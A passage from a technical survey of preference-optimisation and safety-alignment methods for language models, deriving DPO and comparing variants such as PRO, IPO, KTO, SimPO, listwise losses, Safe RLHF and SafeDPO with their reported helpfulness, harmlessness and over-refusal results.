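For the scores −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5, the first pick adds 1.13 to the ranking part of the loss and the second adds 0.44, for a total of 1.57. If training swaps the top two scores, the total falls to 1.38. RRHF's ranking loss would then be zero, but PRO would keep widening the gaps because the Plackett–Luce probability of the correct order is still only about 25%.

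A plain ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another. Song and colleagues therefore also tried multiplying each lower answer's score by the gap between its reward and the better answer's, with rewards from a separate model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this as a way to scale the separation between answers to their difference in quality. In Song and colleagues' experiments, this scaling made little difference as long as the SFT term was included, but without either, the text became incoherent.

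Song and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's data, first with the two original answers to each prompt and then with a third from ChatGPT. One reward model ordered the longer lists and a different one graded the results, which is a fairer arrangement than RRHF's. These are the mean rewards, where higher is better. The first row is SFT on the preferred answer, or on the highest-scoring one when there were three:

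| Method | Harmless part, two answers | All parts, two answers | Harmless part, ChatGPT answer added | All parts, ChatGPT answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best answer | 55.96 | 48.83 | 67.85 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 55.05 | 48.93 | 61.97 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 53.98 | 52.25 | 64.63 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 54.43 | 52.75 | 67.81 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 62.96 | 55.35 | 73.08 | 67.97 |

With two answers to rank, PRO was the only method that scored better than plain imitation on the harmless part. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness because it is largely a matter of tone and politeness. If so, PRO may have scored higher partly because its answers were more polite.

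When the third answer came from Alpaca instead of ChatGPT, DPO scored 59.27 overall and PRO 58.72, so the paper's claim that PRO beat every fine-tuned baseline is not quite right. The table also shows how much the added answers matter. Imitation, which used the ranking only to pick the best answer, gained 15 points from the ChatGPT answers, while PRO gained 12.6.

GPT-4 and human judges disagreed about PRO's safety. On the harmless part, GPT-4 preferred PRO's replies to the dataset's preferred answers 60% of the time and the dataset's answers 35% of the time. People preferred PRO 20% of the time and the dataset's answers 25%, with ties in the rest. Across all parts, the human result was nearly even, at 22.5% to 21.25%. When the SFT term was removed, the harmless reward rose from 62.96 to 67.20, but the replies' overlap in wording with the reference answers fell by almost half. The reward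 may therefore be measuring something other than safety.

### Deriving DPO

RRHF and PRO use the policy's probabilities as scores because this seems reasonable and works. Rafailov and colleagues derived their score from the objective that RLHF already uses. For one prompt x, that objective is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

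Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can then go inside the logarithm, because r/β is the log of exp(r/β). The task becomes to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The expression under the fraction would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), makes it one:

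$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and the KL divergence is smallest when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference model's distribution reweighted to favour answers with a high reward.

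This formula is no use by itself, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain β log Z(x), so that term cancels:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

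The three answers from the background section can serve as a check. They had scores of 2, 1 and 0, the reference model gave each a probability of one third, and with β = 1 the best policy gave them 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing each of the policy's probabilities by one third and taking the log gives 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Each result is below the original score by 1.31, which is log Z(x), so the gaps between the answers are still exactly one point.

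The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π*, and to minimise the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(u_w-u_l)\big)\big], \qquad u_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)} \;\text{ for } i = w,\, l$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the policy's own log-ratio as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a log-ratio of this kind can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so the substitution loses no generality in principle.

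The gradient of the loss raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. It also gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards put in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

If β = 1 and training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The loss falls by the same amount if the chosen answer's probability halves and the rejected one's drops to an eighth of its original value, which is a case of likelihood displacement.

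The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution if the policy can represent any distribution. With a limited set of training pairs, the two methods may still produce different policies, because RLHF with PPO trains on new answers from the policy and DPO does not.

In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references 61% of the time in GPT-4 evaluations, compared with 57% for PPO's. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data and used GPT-4 to compare the helpfulness of the replies with that of the dataset's preferred ones. The only PPO model they tried there was a public one, and they could not get it to beat an untrained baseline, so the dialogue experiment was a weak comparison of DPO with PPO. They did not measure harmlessness,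 although the dataset was partly about it.

### IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

DPO's loss is easy to modify, and researchers have published many variants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* sorts them by data, learning framework, policy constraint and the model property they address. Four of the best known are identity preference optimisation (IPO), Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO).

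Here, u is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and p is the answer's average log-probability per token, as in RRHF. The subscripts w and l mark the chosen and rejected answers.

| Method | Loss | What it changes from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(u_w − u_l)) | |
| IPO | (u_w − u_l − 1/(2τ))² | Aims for a fixed gap, set by τ, instead of an ever larger one |
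| KTO | 1 − σ(β(u − z)) for a good answer, 1 − σ(β(z − u)) for a bad one | Needs a label on each answer, not pairs; z is a baseline estimated from the KL divergence |
| ORPO | SFT loss − λ log σ(log odds_w − log odds_l) | Drops the reference model and combines SFT and preference training; the odds are P/(1 − P), with P = e^p |
| SimPO | −log σ(β(p_w − p_l) − γ) | Drops the reference model, averages over length and demands a margin γ |

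KTO's full loss also has separate weights for good and bad answers. KTO is the natural fit for datasets with a safety label on every answer, because it counts an unsafe answer as bad even when the only alternative was worse. The other methods in the table learn only from the order, so when both answers are unsafe, they still treat one as preferred. ORPO and RRHF also train the policy to imitate that answer.

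IPO's fixed target matters most when a pair always carries the same label. DPO can always reduce its loss on such a pair by widening the gap, and β only weakly restrains this widening. IPO penalises a gap that is too wide or too narrow. ORPO and SimPO save memory by dropping the reference model, but they also lose the explicit tie to its behaviour, so it is less clear what preserves any sensible refusals the model has already learned from SFT.

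### Does a list teach more than a pair?

DPO extends to longer rankings with little trouble. If s_i is β times the log-ratio for the answer in place i, the Plackett–Luce version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

All the answers share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels at every pick. Rafailov and colleagues derived this version but did not test it.

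Developers could instead split the ranking into pairs and use ordinary DPO. This keeps every comparison but treats the pairs as independent observations, even though they all came from one judgement. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) argues that this wastes statistical information.

PRO's results suggest that little is lost by ignoring the order of the answers below the best one. Song and colleagues tested a version that only compared the best answer with all the rest. With three answers per prompt, the full loss beat this version by 0.6 points when the extra answer came from Alpaca and by 0.2 when it came from ChatGPT. Longer lists generally helped, up to the maximum of five answers, but they also contain more text, often from a stronger model. Variety seemed to matter too. With four answers per prompt, adding one from Alpaca and one from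 Curie, a weaker OpenAI model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca.

Liu and colleagues object that both DPO and its Plackett–Luce version ignore how much better one answer is than another. Their method, LiPO-λ, gives each pair of answers a weight:

$$\Delta_{i,j} = \left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here ψ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and τ is the answer's current place in the policy's own ranking. The first factor is large when the labels are far apart. The second is large when one of the answers is near the top, where mistakes matter most. The two lists mentioned earlier have labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. If the policy ranks both correctly, the comparison of top and bottom counts about fifty times as much in the first list as in the second. This is useful for safety data, provided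 that the labels reflect danger and not just general quality.

To test LiPO-λ, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from a small model and had a larger one compare them. They report that LiPO-λ clearly beat DPO and SLiC and steadily improved as the lists grew. However, they used only the helpful part of Anthropic's dialogue data, which leaves out the comparisons most relevant to safety.

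Two papers from 2026 compared lists and pairs more directly. Haldar and colleagues trained on rankings of five answers and gave ordinary DPO and its Plackett–Luce version the same number of training steps. They then measured the Spearman correlation between the policy's ranking of held-out answers and the target ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.100 with pairs and 0.113 with lists. Lists also scored higher in two other models, by about 0.005. These gains are small, even though equal steps may well have let the listwise method get through more comparisons, since a ranking of five contains ten pairs.

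The method that Haldar and colleagues propose, f-RPO, gained considerably more. It treats training as a way to separate two distributions, one made up of higher-ranked answers and the other of lower-ranked ones. One version uses total variation, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. For a list of three, its loss works out as

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\tfrac{6}{9}\,\sigma(s_1)-\tfrac{1}{9}\,\sigma(s_2)+\tfrac{7}{9}\,\sigma(s_3)\right]$$

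Training pushes the best answer up, the worst down, and the middle up very slightly. With only two answers, this becomes a pairwise method, and Haldar and colleagues place KTO in the same family. On the same small Qwen model, the total-variation version reached a correlation of 0.149, and a version based on a different divergence reached 0.165.

GPT-4.1-mini compared the replies with the untrained base model's on 805 general instructions and judged that they had improved too. The total-variation version won 81% of the comparisons for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 55% for a Llama model with 8 billion. DPO under Plackett–Luce won 57% and 49%, so it did not improve the larger model's replies. The choice of loss for the list made more difference here than the change from pairs to lists.

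These rankings were unusually clean, because Haldar and colleagues discarded lists in which neighbouring answers had similar scores. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, studied what happens when the order is wrong. Their loss mixes the observed ranking σ* with the worst possible one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\sigma^*) + \rho\,\max_{\sigma}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\sigma)$$

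A list of K answers has K! possible orders, but Wu and colleagues proved that the order with the highest loss is always the reverse of the policy's own ranking, so a single sort finds it. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the observed order, the ordinary loss is 0.72 and the reversed order's loss is 3.72. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.87. If training increases the scores to 20, 10 and 0, the ordinary loss drops almost to zero, but the robust loss rises to 1.5. The method therefore penalizes very high confidence in any one ranking.

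Wu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four AI-scored answers to each prompt, and deliberately spoiled some of the rankings by moving a lower answer to the top. They measured Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, against clean rankings:

| Model and training labels | DPO on pairs | Plackett–Luce | Robust Plackett–Luce, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
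| Qwen3-0.6B, every ranking spoiled | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-8B, every ranking spoiled | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

With clean labels, training on lists helped the larger model and slightly hurt the smaller one. When every ranking had a false winner, lists did better on both models, probably because the rest of the order still contained some correct information. Adding the robust term increased that advantage but slightly worsened results on clean data. Real labels lie somewhere between these extremes. When 40% of the rankings had a false winner, the three methods were within 0.03 of one another on both models.

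In a second experiment, the policy wrote its own candidates and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained 8-billion-parameter model's replies with the dataset's chosen answers. The model won 25.0% of the time after training on pairs and 23.8% after training on lists of four. Adding the robust term at ρ = 0.05 raised these win rates to 27.7% and 28.9%. The robust term accounted for most of the gain, and the longer list contributed very little.

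The evidence therefore supports ranking several answers when a labeller has to read the prompt anyway, but it gives no strong reason to expect that training with a listwise loss will make a model safer.

### Which methods faced a safety test

| Method | Main training data | Main measures | Separate result for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Anthropic, helpful and harmless | Reward-model score, human comparisons | No |
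| PRO | Anthropic, helpful and harmless | Reward-model score, GPT-4 and human comparisons | Yes |
| DPO | Film reviews, Reddit summaries, Anthropic dialogue | Sentiment score, GPT-4 and human comparisons | No |
| LiPO-λ | Reddit summaries, helpful part of Anthropic's data | Preference comparisons | No |
| f-RPO | UltraFeedback prompts | Rank correlation, GPT-4.1-mini comparisons | No |
| Robust Plackett–Luce | UltraFeedback | Rank correlation, reward-model score, GPT-4 comparisons | No |

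Only the PRO experiments separate harmlessness from general preference, and their human judges saw no improvement over the dataset's own answers. None of the main comparisons measures attack success rate or over-refusal, so a method could score best in all of them and still answer the spyware request. Changing the loss cannot correct this if the labels do not record which answers are unsafe. Later methods such as SafeDPO add that information to the pairs.

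## Treating safety as a separate constraint

A labeller who must say which answer to the spyware prompt is better overall has to weigh doing what the user asked (answer A) against protecting the partner (answer B). Some labellers will pick A and others B, and the record shows only their choices. A model trained on many such choices learns a mixture of the labellers' priorities that nobody decided on.

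Clear instructions could make the labellers more consistent, but a single score could still let usefulness make up for harm. If everyone agreed to rate answers by their helpfulness minus their harm, a detailed, well-written spyware guide could beat a polite refusal. Most people would instead want a limit on harm, above which no amount of usefulness makes an answer acceptable and below which the more helpful answer wins. A score learned from rankings alone cannot express such a limit, because it has no natural zero.

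*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Researchers who checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones. Ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences made the model clearly more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than training with separate labels did. Asking separate questions reduced the confusion but didn't eliminate it, since crowdworkers still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons.

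### Safe RLHF

In Safe RLHF, an annotator checks each answer against 14 categories of harm and labels it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. The annotator then ranks pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, as in PKU-SafeRLHF. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores.

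Let y_a be the more harmful answer in a pair and y_b the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The cost model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_a)-C(x,y_b)) + \log\sigma(s_a\,C(x,y_a)) + \log\sigma(s_b\,C(x,y_b))\big]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero.

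For example, if the spyware answer has a cost of 2 and the warning has a cost of −1, the loss is 0.49. Raising both costs by 3 leaves the ranking term unchanged, but the loss increases to 2.18 because the safe warning now has a positive cost. The labels therefore fix the score's zero point, which rankings alone cannot do.

The ideal goal is to maximise the reward while never producing an answer with a positive cost. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues replaced the rule with a limit on the average:

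$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

A larger d makes the limit stricter. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a separate constraint:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The multiplier λ sets how heavily harm is penalized. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. The policy update uses PPO to raise R − λC. The multiplier update raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when the average cost is under the limit.

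Suppose the spyware answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, and the warning has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0, the spyware answer scores 2 and the warning 1, so the policy learns to give the spyware answer. The average cost then exceeds the limit and λ begins to rise. Once λ passes one third, the warning scores higher and the policy shifts towards it. When the average cost drops below the limit, λ falls again, so the policy isn't pushed towards harmlessness long after it has become safe enough. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, adjusting λ during training gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of seven fixed values.

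A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still give dangerous answers. If nine answers each have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies the constraint when d = 0. Very safe answers can offset a dangerous one, much as helpfulness can offset harm when a single score combines them.

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they collected three to six answers to each prompt, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model with adversarial prompts and added the successful ones to the prompt set. Pairs with two unsafe answers fell from 44% of the data in the first round to 6% in the third.

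On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these differences correspond to beating Alpaca about 89% and 80% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the differences were 245 and 268 points.

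These are large improvements, but Alpaca was an easy model to improve on, since more than half of its answers to these prompts were harmful. The test prompts came from the 14 harm categories, existing datasets and the team's own attacks, so the results are weaker evidence of how Beaver handles everyday requests. The cost model's accuracy at separating safe answers from unsafe ones also fell from 95.6% in the first round to 85.9% in the third. A cost model with that error rate can still guide training, but a policy can satisfy its constraint and still be unsafe.

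### Single and separate preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF

The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset lets researchers test separate labels on a larger scale. It has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 prompt–answer pairs with safety labels and 166,800 preference comparisons. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and three versions of Alpaca with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote the answers. More than 28 annotators labelled the answers with help from AI.

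Ji and colleagues define the three levels of severity by how far the harm spreads and who must deal with it. Minor harm affects individuals briefly, and they recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires a government or a professional to step in. Severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time and requires a national or international response. A cost model trained only on safe and unsafe labels treats a rude joke and a plan for an epidemic alike, except where the harmlessness ranking compares them.

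The annotators also gave a single overall preference that weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. Ji and colleagues trained all three Alpaca models on these single preferences and, in separate runs, on the two separate rankings. They also trained on BeaverTails, an earlier dataset with separate rankings. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against its untrained version, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness:

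| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate rankings | PKU-SafeRLHF, single preference | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 76.8 / 83.7 | 81.4 / 86.1 | 87.3 / 86.5 |
| Alpaca2 | 78.7 / 63.8 | 84.3 / 88.6 | 87.4 / 94.0 |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9 / 77.1 | 82.5 / 86.8 | 87.8 / 92.5 |

Within PKU-SafeRLHF, separate rankings gave better results than single preferences on both measures for all three models, although Alpaca1's harmlessness barely changed. However, Ji and colleagues used ordinary RLHF for the single preferences and Safe RLHF for the separate rankings, so the gain could come from the labels, the cost model or the moving multiplier. Single preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF also gave better results than separate rankings from BeaverTails. Separate labels probably help, but they did not make up for differences between the datasets.

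### Constraints without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF uses six networks during training because it adds a cost model and a second value function to PPO's four. Several later methods keep the constraint but replace PPO with a direct loss.

Constrained DPO still trains reward and cost models first, but it uses them only to relabel the preference pairs. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, it scores each answer by r − λc and marks the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen. With the rewards and costs from the earlier example, the spyware answer scores higher when λ = 0 and the warning scores higher when λ = 1. Ordinary DPO then trains on the new pairs. The method adjusts λ between rounds of DPO, so it still searches for the right penalty on harm, but it avoids PPO's constant sampling and scoring of new answers.

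In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues object that this kind of repeated adjustment can be unstable. Their approach, CAN, calculates the best λ before training the policy, then builds preference pairs from the combined score. Like constrained DPO, it needs separate reward and safety models, but it trains the policy only once.

Stepwise alignment, or SACPO, trains first for helpfulness and then for safety. The reason this can work is visible in the formula for the best policy. If the reward is r − λc, the solution from the derivation of DPO becomes

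$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{after helpfulness training}}\; e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first part is already the best policy for helpfulness alone. Developers can therefore run a direct method on helpfulness rankings, use the result as the new reference model, and then run a direct method again on safety rankings. This procedure, called SACPO, needs no separate reward or cost model.

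In the running example, helpfulness training with β = 1 gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If A has a cost of 2, B and C each have a cost of −1, and λ = 1, safety training ideally changes these to 9%, 67% and 24%. The model would still give A, the spyware answer, 9% of the time. A higher λ would reduce that share but not to zero. With limited data, the second stage can undo some of what the model learned in the first, so the actual probabilities may differ.

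### How SafeDPO works

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, go back to the rule that Safe RLHF had relaxed. They require every answer the policy can produce to have a cost of zero or less. To build this into the reward, they leave the helpfulness reward unchanged for safe answers and set it to minus infinity for unsafe ones:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y)\le 0 \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

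The best policy is again the reference model multiplied by exp(r_c/β), a factor that is zero for every unsafe answer. In the running example, A's probability drops to zero, while B and C get 73% and 27%. The constraint doesn't change the ratio between B and C, so the choice among safe answers still depends on helpfulness.

Nobody can observe r_c directly, but it determines which answer should win in most pairs. A safe answer must beat an unsafe one. Two safe answers keep the order that the labellers gave them for helpfulness. If both answers are unsafe, the model should give both zero probability, so their order doesn't matter. SafeDPO therefore needs only helpfulness rankings and a safety label for each answer. It edits the data and then trains with a DPO loss.

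Here is the rule applied to three pairs of answers to the spyware prompt. Answer D is the reply from earlier sections that explains how to copy the partner's messages from a backup.

| Pair | More helpful answer | Safety labels | What SafeDPO does | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | B, the warning | Both safe | Keeps the pair | B chosen, C rejected |
| A and B | A, the monitoring app | A unsafe, B safe | Swaps the order | B chosen, A rejected |
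| A and D | A, the monitoring app | Both unsafe | Discards the pair | None |

SafeDPO also keeps a pair if the more helpful answer is safe and the other is unsafe. The edited data contain a single ranking that puts safe answers above unsafe ones and orders the rest by helpfulness. One ranking can therefore serve both safety and helpfulness, as long as someone has labeled which answers are unsafe.

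Discarding pairs in which both answers are unsafe avoids training a model to prefer the less harmful one, but it also wastes data. SafeDPO would have discarded 44% of the pairs in Safe RLHF's first round. Many of the prompts behind those pairs probably show where the model most needs to improve. If every answer collected for a prompt is unsafe, a model trained with SafeDPO learns nothing from that prompt until someone adds a safe answer.

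#### The margin

Kim and colleagues worried that edited pairs alone would suppress unsafe answers too slowly, so they added a margin Δ to the loss. As before, u is an answer's log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Let h be 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. For each edited pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(u_w-u_l) - (h_l-h_w)\Delta\big)$$

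If both answers are safe, the margin is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. If the rejected answer is unsafe, the chosen one has to lead by an extra Δ before the loss becomes small.

The main experiments used β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. With these settings, a pair with one unsafe answer initially pushes the policy about twice as hard as a pair of safe answers. That push falls to half its maximum only when u_w − u_l reaches 100, which for 100-token answers is a shift of about 1 in log-probability per token. A larger margin hardly increases the initial push but makes it last longer. Kim and colleagues found that a margin of 50 made the model less helpful, and recommend values up to 10.

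They also proved that the margin does not change the ideal policy, because that policy already gives unsafe answers no probability. The proof assumes that the safety labels are consistent. Suppose the safety labels are reversed in one in ten of a group of otherwise identical pairs. If w denotes the truly safe answer, the loss is lowest when β(u_w − u_l) is about 2.2 without a margin and about 12 with a margin of 10. The margin can therefore make the policy much more certain than noisy labels justify.

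#### The assumption that a safe answer exists

The derivation assumes that the reference model gives safe answers some minimum total probability δ on every prompt. Without this minimum, the rule would exclude every answer and leave no valid policy. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a model can always refuse safely.

This assumption is reasonable for a request for spyware. It is less convincing for someone in immediate danger, because an abrupt refusal could itself do harm. It also sets no minimum for how useful the safe answer must be. If the only safe answer is a one-line refusal that the reference model gives once in a thousand attempts, the ideal policy gives that refusal every time. The ideal policy also never produces a harmless answer that is mislabeled as unsafe, however useful that answer is.

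The proof also describes an ideal policy, while a real one is trained on a limited number of pairs. An unsafe answer that never appears in the data gets no direct penalty, so training does not guarantee that its probability will be zero.

### How SafeDPO performed

Kim and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a smaller dataset with about 27,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples. Most of their models started from the same version of Alpaca-7B, which they had fine-tuned on that data. For SACPO and its variant P-SACPO, they tested the developers' released models, so those comparisons are less controlled.

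A reward model scored helpfulness on a scale where the SFT model was 0 and the DPO model trained on helpfulness was 10. A cost model and GPT-4 measured the harmless ratio. The team also used XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that look risky, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the XSTest answers, and both full and partial refusals of safe prompts counted as over-refusal.

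| Method | Helpfulness | Harmless, cost model | Harmless, GPT-4 | Harmless, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.00 | 45.5% | 53.0% | not tested | not tested |
| DPO on helpfulness | 10.00 | 37.6% | 43.4% | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 0.52 | 75.7% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO without unsafe winners | 9.08 | 49.8% | 58.7% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 3.2% |
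| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.6% | 96.1% | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 85.5% | 94.1% | 84.5% | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 12.4% |

DPO on helpfulness rankings left the model less safe than it was after SFT, which is the strongest evidence here that such rankings can reward harmful answers. Removing every pair with an unsafe winner helped only a little. SafeDPO did much better because, when the losing answer in such a pair is safe, it reverses the pair's order instead of removing it.

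SafeDPO had the highest harmless ratio on all three safety measures, although the cost model had learned from related data. On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the 200 unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. On the 250 safe prompts, SafeDPO refused 31 and Safe RLHF refused 8. A service for the general public might not accept 23 more needless refusals in exchange for 31 fewer harmful answers, because it gets far more harmless questions than attacks. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the hard constraint, but they tested it with a margin of 10 and did not report over-refusal at other margins, so the margin may also have contributed.

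The margin had a strong effect in some other tests. Adding it to DPO trained on harmlessness rankings raised the harmless ratio from 76.8% to 93.9% and the helpfulness score from 1.04 to 3.43. SafeDPO scored 97.2% and 4.86 in the same tests. Adding the margin to DPO trained on helpfulness rankings raised the harmless ratio only to 51.6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the edited pairs matter most. This is clearly true when the starting data favor unsafe answers, but with harmlessness rankings, the margin alone closed most of the gap between DPO and SafeDPO.

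SafeDPO again did better than Safe RLHF when the team trained each method with three random seeds. Its mean helpfulness was 4.38 (standard error 0.11), compared with 3.25 (standard error 0.54) for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO's harmless ratio was between 95.5% and 97.9% on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Training took 1,388 seconds with SafeDPO and about 35,200 with Safe RLHF, including its reward and cost models. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to PPO, which has to generate and score new answers throughout training. Because SafeDPO was about 25 times faster, even a developer who doubts its safety advantage might choose it.

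### Why the helpfulness scores disagree

People ranked the methods' helpfulness very differently. Kim and colleagues had three models answer the last 100 test questions twice, and five annotators judged whether each answer was safe and whether it was helpful:

| Model | Share judged safe | Share judged helpful |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

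The reward model and GPT-4 both ranked the SFT model last for helpfulness, but human raters clearly ranked it first. The human raters scored SafeDPO and Safe RLHF nearly the same on helpfulness and safety, so their ratings do not confirm SafeDPO's lead in the automatic tests.

The main reason is that the judges used different definitions of helpfulness. Kim and colleagues told the annotators to ignore safety when judging helpfulness. In one example from the instructions, a user wanted to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. An answer with practical advice counted as helpful but harmful, and one that suggested healthier ways to handle frustration counted as harmless but unhelpful. By this standard, a model that refuses dangerous requests is bound to lose helpfulness points, even if its refusals are excellent.

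GPT-4 did almost the opposite when it scored replies for helpfulness. When a user asked for the best scams, it rated a detailed list of frauds 1 or 2 out of 10, depending on the instructions. It rated SafeDPO's reply, which discouraged fraud and suggested legal ways to earn money, between 8 and 10. SafeDPO therefore gained helpfulness points for being safe.

Kim and colleagues say that the dataset's labels also often rate safe, constructive answers as helpful and harmful ones as less helpful. This may explain some of the reward model's disagreement with people, but not all of it, because the model trained with DPO on helpfulness received the highest reward although only 37.6% of its answers were harmless. The reward model may also have scored answers higher for a style that preference training encourages and SFT does not.

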